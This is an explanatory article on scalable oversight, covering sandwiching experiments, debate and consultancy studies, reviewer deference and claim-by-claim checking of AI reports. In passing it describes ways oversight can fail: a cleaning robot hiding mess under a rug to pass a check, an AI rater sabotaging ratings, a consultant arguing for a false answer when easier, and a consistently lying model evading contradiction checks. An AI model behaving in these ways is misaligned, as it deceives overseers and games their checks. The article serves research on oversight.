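# Scalable oversight for expert knowledge, images, sound and video: how people can check AI outputs they cannot fully evaluate

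## What it means to check work you could not do yourself

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose outputs they cannot reliably evaluate without help. Its methods include dividing an output into parts small enough for a person to check, and giving the person who must judge the output, called the reviewer, an AI assistant that looks for errors. Google DeepMind's researchers call the field amplified oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that "scalable oversight" can also mean supervising a very large number of inputs, which is a different problem.

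A patient asked HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer questions from the public, whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The physician said no, because the condition usually follows from a collapsed lung, doctors treat it with a drainage tube, and lung reduction is an elective operation unsuited to an acute problem. Given the same question, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, said the operation might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay reader can understand both answers but cannot tell from the wording which is right.

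Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 HealthTap questions, generated GPT-3 answers to them and asked four physicians to grade the accuracy of those answers. In one experiment, 96 lay participants then judged a mix of doctors' and AI answers without knowing the source. They called 81% of the doctors' answers valid, along with 95% of the AI answers the physicians had graded as accurate and 87% of those graded as poor. The difference between the doctors' answers and the poor AI answers was not statistically significant. The eight-point difference between accurate and poor AI answers matters most for oversight, because it shows that the lay participants' judgments barely distinguished the two.

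The grades are open to some doubt because the physicians who gave them knew that the answers came from an AI system. Six other physicians, who judged answers without knowing whether they came from an AI system, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and GPT-3's. Some of the "poor" answers may therefore have been better than their grade. Every experiment of this kind needs someone to supply a reference answer, which the experimenters treat as correct and hide from the reviewer.

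### When checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for scalable oversight comes from the fact that people can often check an answer they could not have found. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still confirm that each row, column and box of a finished grid contains every digit once. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, uses sudoku as a leading example of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, and *The P vs NP problem* introduces the open question of whether a computer can also solve all of them quickly. People can also check a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, regardless of how the solution was found. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) concludes that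 an unreliable AI solution is tolerable where verifying it takes far less work than producing it.

Checking a cited quotation is a common example. A reviewer needs no expertise to open the document and search for the words, but finding them does not show whether they support the claim.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so we can't generalize from it to tasks outside it. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is, as far as anyone knows, about as hard as factoring it. If whoever multiplied the primes also supplies them, the check becomes trivial. How hard an output is to verify therefore depends partly on what comes with it, and much oversight research tries to get AI systems to supply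 information that makes their outputs easier to check, as the primes do here.

Long texts are harder to check. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A reviewer has to check every step of a long argument before approving it, because a single bad step can invalidate it. In *Tampered ML* (2026), validators with graduate-level training in machine learning compared an original research design with a tampered version without knowing which was which. They picked the original in 123 of 210 cases (59%) and the tampered design in 73, and could not decide in the other 14. Random guessing would have picked the original about half the time. The exercise was meant to validate the test items, so some of the tampering may not have made the design meaningfully worse, and most items had only one judge. Even so, 59% is a poor score for people working in their own field. Confirming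 an error that somebody else has pointed out usually takes much less work than finding it, and AI critics and debates are designed to use that difference.

Some outputs cannot be tested at all. Another HealthTap question concerned occipital neuralgia, a nerve pain in the head, and GPT-3 answered that no single definitive test for it exists. A reviewer checking such a diagnosis can compare it only with another clinician's judgment, and two clinicians may make the same mistake.

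### Why a reviewer cannot judge an output

A reviewer may lack the knowledge the task requires, lack access to the image or source behind the output, have too little time, or trust the system too readily. These problems are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with another.

The standard evidence on missing knowledge is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing would get 25%, and people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%. AI systems now score much higher than either group. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA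 Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions, which both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts missed. That page lists the 34% and 65% beside this subset, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports them for the full set, so they are only loosely comparable with the model's score. A non-expert who marked GPT-6 Astra's answers on the subset would have almost no basis for spotting the few that are wrong.

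Searching the web does help when the answer is online. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tested people without specialist training on the UK government's public health guidance. They used a search engine, spent about two minutes on each question and got 88% of 600 questions right, against an estimated ceiling of 97%. The GPQA non-experts struggled as much because of the kind of question as because they lacked a degree.

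Even an expert may be unable to check an AI output without seeing the information behind it. *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, an essay on designing AI products, describes a company's AI data agent that answers a question about last quarter's revenue with only a figure, $4.21 million. An accountant who knows everything necessary about revenue can still check that figure only by redoing the work. Similarly, a radiologist can't check an AI system's description of a scan without seeing the scan. Missing information also affects training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that if an output's quality depends on something the reviewer never sees, that quality can't be determined from what the reviewer does see, and a model trained on the reviewer's labels will learn the wrong thing.

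In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had too little time to check every grade an AI system had given on student tests. They had the expertise, the students' answers and a sample solution, but only 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

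The remaining reason is a bias towards believing the system, which affects even people who could have judged the item correctly on their own. Jain and colleagues cite research on disinformation by Schmitt and colleagues in which written AI explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. More knowledge or time might not have helped, because the explanations themselves misled them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats a related habit, looking mainly for evidence that supports an answer already given, as a basic challenge for oversight by human judges. In its two studies, none of the more elaborate procedures outperformed letting people question the model about the answer it had chosen.

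### Where the verdicts go

Developers use reviewers' verdicts to train and evaluate models, and organisations that deploy AI systems use them to catch errors in operation. The field grew out of the training use, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people usually choose the better of two outputs for the same request. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. Training therefore aims at what people prefer, as a proxy for what developers want. If people reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will produce confident wrong answers. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike worried that the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do keeps rising, while the difficulty of the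 tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the first overtakes the second.

In evaluation, a verdict feeds into a model's score or a decision about releasing it, and an error misleads whoever relies on that score but doesn't change the model. In deployment, the reviewer has to catch a bad output before it does harm. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk applications. Faas and colleagues, drawing on Sterz and colleagues, list four conditions for an overseer to be effective: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly.

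People cannot review everything an AI system does in training or deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action, even if the methods for it work. It describes handing most oversight to cheaper AI systems, which act as judges or reward models during training and as monitors in deployment. These cheaper systems will be less accurate than careful human oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

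### Origins of the term

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want to maximise something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot can pass that check by pushing the mess under a rug. The paper's main suggestion was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the robot receives its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and must learn which easily measured signals predict it, and under what conditions. A first experiment could supply the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task and measure how much this slowed learning.

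In that example the user can judge the office, and the only obstacle is the cost. Later work also applied the term to cases that a reviewer could not judge even with unlimited time. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well.

Three proposals from 2018 addressed that harder version. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of a model to answer, and the model then trains on the combined result. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and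 colleagues, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people first train AI assistants on the easier job of helping with evaluation, then use them to evaluate systems that do harder jobs.

### Reliance, bias and calibration

All three proposals put an AI system between the reviewer and the output, so the quality of the check depends on how the reviewer uses that system. Reviewers can over-rely on AI help, accepting it when it is wrong and doing worse than they would without it, or under-rely on it, failing to use it when it is right. A total score can hide both problems, so *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, recommends splitting the results by whether the assistant was correct.

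Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 items right. Reviewers working alone would get 56 of those 80 right and 14 of the other 20, for a total of 70. With the assistant, they get 76 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, for a total of 82. Researchers call this complementarity, because people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. It can occur even when reviewers misplace their trust. Here, their score on the 20 items the assistant gets wrong falls from 14 to 6, which is over-reliance, and they still miss 4 of the 80 items it gets right, which is under-reliance.

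Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own checking, and it appears in results as over-reliance. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit evidence for a view one already holds. It becomes a problem for oversight when the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and adopts it. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A well-calibrated rater, human or AI, is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The lay participants in Shekar and colleagues' study were badly calibrated. When asked whether a doctor or an AI system had written an answer, they were right about half the time, and for the doctors' answers their average confidence was 3.94 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

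### Whether to keep people in the loop

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate than people on average. First, people may still be better on some items. Jain and colleagues found this in their own fact-checking study, where people beat a generally more accurate AI rater on the items where its confidence was low. A team whose members fail in different ways is also harder for a model in training to fool. Second, people are the source of information about what people want, which changes over time. Third, an AI rater might sabotage the rating process. People might too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people and very little with dishonest AI systems.

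Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, argues instead that people must not be the ones who check what AI produces, because they are too slow. A careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate one research paper, and an AI system can draft fifty in that time. People also don't reliably improve the results. Jain and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people have more trouble improving on an AI system when it performs better alone than they do. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots' answers to patients' questions about weight-loss surgery scored higher for accuracy and completeness than even an expert group's answers, although the researchers had chosen general questions that they expected chatbots to get right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that knowledge workers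 increasingly pass their work to chatbots, so a review assigned to a person may actually be done by AI.

The argument from values can also be challenged. People contradict themselves and one another, and an AI system that could predict how a committee would rule might simply act on its prediction. But the committee would still have to make some rulings, particularly on new kinds of question, so that someone could check the system's predictions against them from time to time.

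The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Monperrus's arithmetic rules out having people read everything, but it is a much weaker objection to having them read a sample, or only the items on which an AI rater is unsure. The argument from values supports giving people a say in what counts as a good answer, but not having them mark chemistry answers. The argument from trust seems the hardest to dismiss, because the whole dispute rests on the premise that AI raters are more accurate, and somebody has to establish that by checking them against reference answers. Jain and colleagues expect reference answers to become harder to collect as AI systems approach and pass the experts who now provide them.

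## Testing a review procedure on questions with known answers

The most direct way to test a review procedure is to try it on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed such an experiment in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the reviewers and that of experts. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, which had been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on plenty of outdated and mistaken medical writing. People with no medical training would have to get only sound advice from it, without consulting a clinician or a medical text.

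In a sandwiching experiment, the experimenters first choose a task on which the model does better than the reviewers do alone but still makes enough mistakes for their checking to matter. Experts or an existing answer key supply reference answers, which are hidden from the reviewers. The reviewers then apply the procedure being tested, such as a conversation with the model or a debate between two copies of it, and give their final answers. The experimenters then score those answers against the reference answers.

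*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuller version in which the reviewers may also retrain the model, and continue until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. Experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own supervision. The researchers revise the procedure and repeat the cycle, aiming for a procedure that reviewers could get right at the first attempt. Reviewers would need to do so with a system that outperforms every expert, because nobody could tell them afterwards that they had gone wrong.

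This method needs reference answers that experts agree on. They might not agree, for example, on how much weight an experiment deserves as evidence that an AI agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). If specialists disagree, experimenters have no reference answer to score a reviewer against. The main experiments so far have largely avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions, but these are much more clearly defined than most of the work people want to oversee.

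### An early positive result

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from school, university and professional practice exams. Many of the questions need specialist knowledge. The other task used QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Educated adults can usually answer these after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the experimenters gave participants only five minutes. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

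| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, combined by a confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

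Participants who used the model scored about ten percentage points above its best score on both tasks. They reported some sensible ways of questioning it. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and individual facts before asking the question itself, or cleared the conversation and presented each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

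Only five people worked on each task, and the analysis excluded one from each group because that person scored higher working alone (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) than the model did. Sandwiching requires reviewers who know less than the model, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing the strongest participants makes it harder to see cases where the model's help adds nothing. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no reviewer of a superhuman system could. Seeing the answers probably explains little of the gain, since accuracy with the model improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

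The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the procedure was not good enough for high-stakes use, partly because participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims.

### How much of a gain deference can explain

A review procedure should score higher than the reviewers alone and the model alone. Reviewers who accepted all of the model's answers would get the model's score, so a procedure that scores lower is worse than no review. But reviewers and a model together can beat both scores without anyone evaluating the model's answers.

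Suppose a reviewer faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. The reviewer knows the answers to 40 and has no idea about the other 60. The model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the reviewer knows and on the rest. The reviewer alone would get 70 right on average by guessing on the 60, and the model alone would get 75. If the reviewer answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, together they get 40 + 45 = 85. This is better than either would do alone, even though the reviewer has not evaluated any arguments.

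In general, if the reviewer knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m* whether or not the reviewer knows the answer, the pair scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*. This beats the model's own score, *m*, by *k*(1 − *m*), the share of questions that the reviewer knows and the model gets wrong. Here that is 0.4 × 0.25, or ten percentage points.

Now suppose developers improve the model until it knows everything the reviewer knows, while it remains 75% accurate on the other questions. The model alone and the pair both get 40 + 45 = 85 right, so the gain has disappeared. All 15 remaining errors are on questions where the reviewer copies the model.

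The same arithmetic comes close to Bowman and colleagues' result on MMLU, where each question has four choices. Participants scored 57.2% without the model, so if they guessed blindly whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. Copying the model's direct answers on the rest would have raised their score to about 76%, and they scored 75.4% with its help. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores that people often half-know an answer and that the model was probably weaker on the questions they found hard. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below participants' actual score.

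In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the transcripts of those conversations. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best on questions where they sent no messages at all. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. The researchers found no such relationship between messages and accuracy on QuALITY, where prior knowledge didn't help because the questions were about a fictional story that participants didn't have time to read in full.

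This evidence is indirect. People presumably talk to a model for longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference likely contributed to the result.

Experimenters can measure how much reviewers contribute by asking them for an answer and a confidence level before showing them anything from the AI. They can then calculate the score each reviewer would have gotten by keeping their confident answers and using the model's answers for the rest. If the procedure does no better than that, there is little reason to think the reviewers evaluated the AI's output.

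### Consultancy and open consultancy

In consultancy, a single AI argues to the reviewer for one answer. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a comparison for debate, and in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* he reports that human judges did significantly better with debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also found better results with debate, where human judges reached 88% accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a reviewer in consultancy, which makes consultancy a natural comparison.

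In both sets of experiments, however, the experimenters chose which answer the consultant argued for, and made it the wrong one half the time. This makes consultancy much easier to beat. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it chooses its own answers. A reviewer who always believes it scores 90%, but would score only 50% if the experimenters assigned its answers at random. Under random assignment, reviewers inclined to believe the model also do worse as it becomes more persuasive. A debate procedure that brought reviewers to 80% could therefore beat this version of consultancy by a wide margin, even though they would have scored higher by accepting the model's own answer.

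Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed letting the AI choose which answer to argue for. Developers would train the AI by rewarding it according to how likely the reviewer thinks its chosen answer is to be right. Even an AI trying to mislead people would then get the most reward by arguing for the truth, if the truth is easier to argue for convincingly. When a false answer is easier to defend, the AI would choose that one. Later researchers, including Recchia and colleagues, have used "open consultancy" more loosely for any arrangement in which the AI picks an answer and explains it, without this training. Recchia and colleagues expect Roger's version to be harder to beat than theirs.

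Roger thought researchers should replace random assignment with open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for. Commenters on his post disagreed. One who had worked on the original experiments replied that if a model is 90% accurate, a reviewer can score 90% by accepting every answer without checking it. The commenter argued that this leaves little room for improvement, which makes differences between procedures hard to detect, whereas starting from 50% shows how much useful information each procedure gives the reviewer. The commenter also thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the AI also chooses its own answer.

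Another commenter doubted that a non-expert who hears only one side will find a true claim more convincing than a false one. A skilled arguer could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept whichever they heard. In a debate, the non-expert would hear both cases and have to choose between them.

Random assignment seems useful for comparing how informative two procedures are. But before adopting a procedure, people need to know whether it beats open consultancy, because the practical alternative is to ask the model and read its answer.

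### Two studies that found no gain

Recchia and colleagues compared two simple procedures with open consultancy, using two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language). They chose these subjects because participants were unlikely to know much about them that the model didn't, and so had little to gain from choosing when to defer to it.

In a preliminary study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They first gave their own answers and got 55% right. They then talked to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Before this conversation, half of them read two arguments the model had written, one for each possible answer. Participants could not search the web, and spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

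People who only talked to the model answered 69% of the questions correctly, significantly below the model's own 75%. Those who had also read the two arguments got 73%, which was not significantly different from either figure. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong when asked directly, where help matters most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so participants could have simply believed it. In another 40, they had noticed contradictions in its answers, worked out the right answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that lies competently, or one whose mistaken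 beliefs are consistent with each other.

The main study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's chosen answer and explanation, and revised their estimates. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave final estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

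Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One task was to translate an English sentence about crying at a funeral into Lojban, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two Lojban verbs that distinguished the possible answers.

Participants with this guidance got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each person did around 16 hours of research in total, and on average they scored no better than they would have by accepting every AI answer.

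The researchers recruited participants in two waves. In the first, the group with guidance did significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. That difference disappeared in the second, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and were told more clearly that they could research for longer. The incentives may have changed how people worked, but the second wave had only 39 participants, so chance could also explain the change.

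Ten more people searched the web without seeing any AI answer, and they too averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, web research alone and the AI's answer alone each seem to have led to roughly 75% accuracy, and people who had both did no better.

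### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their web research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to distinguish between the two.

Their notes suggest why. Many assumed the AI was right when they found no evidence against its answer. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. On an evidence-law question, another found several exceptions to the hearsay rule that seemed to apply and nothing that supported the other answer. A wrong legal or medical answer can contain many true statements, and someone who checks only those will find support for them and miss the mistake. Another participant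 did not understand the legal issue well enough to decide, and went with the AI because it was usually right.

Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer, and the evidence is stronger if the research was more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose the AI is right on 75 of 100 questions, and research exposes 10 of its 25 errors without casting doubt on any right answer. The reviewer's confidence in each of the 90 remaining answers should rise from 75% to 83%, because 75 of them are right. Confidence in the 10 exposed errors should fall to zero, so average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%.

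A reviewer who weighs evidence correctly should therefore, on average, become less confident in wrong answers after doing research. The participants' rising confidence suggests that they gave supporting evidence too much weight. But part of the rise could have occurred because they initially trusted the AI less than its 75% accuracy justified.

The AI's guidance was often poor. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess it for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. On average, the experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants may also have followed the suggestions mechanically when they would have done better to think for themselves.

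Recchia and colleagues tested two simple procedures on questions with two possible answers, and say that their null result reveals little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and they think the bias might be weaker where checking is easier, for example when the reviewers are experts.

The sample size also limits the conclusion. The researchers chose 106 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions in 48 (eight percentage points), so they could have missed a smaller one. But scores varied little from person to person, which implies a margin of error of roughly two points on the difference between the groups. This guidance is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit on these 48 questions, though better guidance or different questions might give another result.

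Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which a procedure had beaten open consultancy. Two comparisons from 2026 do not fill that gap, because both used AI models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines whether debate helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers for training. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with other ways of using two AI consultants and reports each consultant's accuracy on its own. Such results can help researchers choose which procedures to try on people, but an AI judge may not share the habits that misled the freelancers.

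### Planted errors and a checklist

Once a review procedure is in use, an organisation can keep testing its reviewers by planting outputs with known faults in the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that build and test software, recommends tracking this catch rate over time. It also recommends comparing how often reviewers override the AI with how often the AI is known to be wrong. If the AI is wrong on 10% of items and reviewers override it on 2%, they are missing at least four in five errors.

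Measuring a catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, while catching 160 out of 200 narrows the range to 74% to 85%. The planted errors also need to resemble the ones the AI makes, since reviewers may spot a crude error and still miss a subtle one. Someone also needs to confirm that each planted error is a real error, which was uncertain for some of the altered research designs in *Tampered ML*. Reviewers should see items without errors as well, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

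A sound test of a review procedure should meet these conditions:

- Reviewers working alone do clearly worse than the model. A pilot can establish this before the main experiment, so that nobody has to drop strong participants afterwards.
- Experts have verified the reference answers independently and removed any questions they dispute. Reviewers practise on a different task and do not see the reference answers until the test is over.
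- Reviewers record an answer and a confidence level before they see the AI's.
- The results include scores for reviewers alone, the model alone, selective deference and open consultancy. Random-assignment consultancy can be an extra comparison but not a substitute.
- The results appear separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong, with enough of the latter to support a conclusion. Recchia and colleagues' main study had only 12 such questions, and recruiting more people would not have made those questions more representative.
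- The researchers decide in advance what size of improvement would matter, calculate how many reviewers and questions they need to detect it, and publish their planned analysis before collecting data.
- Planted errors continue after the procedure goes into use, and the researchers repeat the full test with harder questions whenever a stronger model replaces the old one.

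## Splitting an output into parts that a person or a program can check

A reviewer who cannot judge a long answer as a whole may still be able to judge its statements one at a time. This takes four steps: extracting the separate claims, finding a source for each, deciding whether the source supports the claim, and combining the verdicts into a judgment of the whole answer. People or AI systems can do any of these steps.

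Suppose a council officer asks an AI research tool whether roundabouts are safer than traffic lights. Its report includes this passage about an imaginary town: "Northfield replaced the lights at eight junctions with roundabouts in 2019. Injury crashes in the town fell by 30% over the next two years, and the work cost less than the council had budgeted." The officer splits the passage into three claims. Council minutes confirm the claims about the junctions and the cost, and police statistics confirm the fall in crashes. But traffic dropped sharply in 2020, and crashes fell by about as much in nearby towns that kept their lights. The passage therefore misleads the officer by implying that the roundabouts caused the fall, even though all three claims are true.

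### How errors enter a claim-by-claim check

Extraction can change a claim. If the report had said that crashes fell by 30% "on preliminary figures" and the extracted claim omitted those words, the officer would check a stronger claim than the report made. Extraction can also miss a claim. The Northfield passage implies but never states that the roundabouts caused the fall in crashes, so a list of its explicit statements leaves out the claim that matters most to the officer.

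The quickest way to find a source is to open the one the report cites. This shows whether the report represents its source correctly, but not whether the source is right. A second source adds no evidence if it has the same origin as the first, such as a press release that several newspapers reprinted.

Two common measures of citation support are the share of citations that support their claims and the share of claims that have a supporting citation. A report can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and attaches one citation to each of 30 of them, and 24 of those citations support their claims. The first measure is then 80% (24 of 30), but the second is only 60% (24 of 40). A tool could raise the first by citing sources only for its safest claims, so a reviewer needs both.

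Deciding whether a source supports a claim can be as simple as finding the same sentence in it, but it may also require calculation or evidence from several places. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined nine datasets that researchers use to test automatic claim checkers, including one drawn from work on AI search engines that cite web pages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on about 30,000 document-claim pairs and kept the 24,000 cases in which its verdict matched the dataset's. In most of these, the model only needed to find a passage that stated or contradicted the claim. Step-by-step checking appeared in no more than about 0.9% of cases in any dataset.

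The full datasets may be somewhat harder than this, because discarding the cases where the model disagreed with the dataset probably removed many of the harder claims. Still, a high score on them is mainly evidence that a checker can find matching text. One specialised checker rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. A smaller model that wrote out its reasoning accepted the claim, but its reasoning wrongly stated that 100°C equals 100°F.

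Rao and Callison-Burch trained that smaller model and studied its mistakes. On general claims, its most common error was to accept a claim that shared words with the document but did not follow from it, which happened in 5.3% of all cases. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from excessive caution. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. On mathematical claims, 43% of its errors were in arithmetic. The model had only one billion parameters, and a larger one would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But anyone choosing an automatic checker should test it on claims from their own field, because the same checker may be too lenient on news and too strict on science.

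The last step is to combine the verdicts. If a checker is right about each claim 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of being right about all 30 claims in a report is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Such a checker is more useful for choosing which claims a person should review. Suppose 5 of 100 claims are false, and the checker flags 4 of them along with 5 of the 95 true ones. The reviewer then has 9 claims to examine instead of 100, but one false claim remains unflagged.

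Counting supported claims can also mislead. A report with 29 of 30 claims supported scores 97%, but the unsupported claim may be the one its recommendation depends on. The reviewer therefore needs to work out which claims the recommendation relies on and check those most carefully.

Checking the listed claims will not reveal what the report left out. Before reading it, the officer could list what a good answer should cover, such as traffic levels, crashes at similar junctions that kept their lights, and injuries to cyclists. This takes some knowledge of the subject, which the officer may lack. A second AI system could draft the list, but it might overlook the same things as the first. Misleading combinations of claims are easier to deal with. The officer can write out the conclusion a reader would draw, in this case that the roundabouts prevented crashes, and check it as a separate claim.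 The police statistics for Northfield alone would clearly be too little evidence for that claim.

### Summarising books in pieces

Claim checking starts from a finished text, but developers can also split the task so that people judge each piece as the AI produces it. Amplification and recursive reward modelling were based on this idea. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021).

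A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them one by one. The program then joined the summaries of neighbouring passages, usually ten or more, and the model summarised the result. These two steps repeated until one summary covered the whole book, which took up to three rounds for books of several hundred thousand words. The model also saw its summaries of earlier parts for context.

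People trained the model by writing summaries of these short inputs and by choosing the better of two that the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, so they did not need to know the rest of the book. Without this method, someone would have had to read the whole book before writing or judging a summary, and Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much.

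Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it on a seven-point scale. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. On average, they were significantly worse than summaries written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because mistakes at each stage passed into the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A reviewer who saw only that passage would have had no reason to object.

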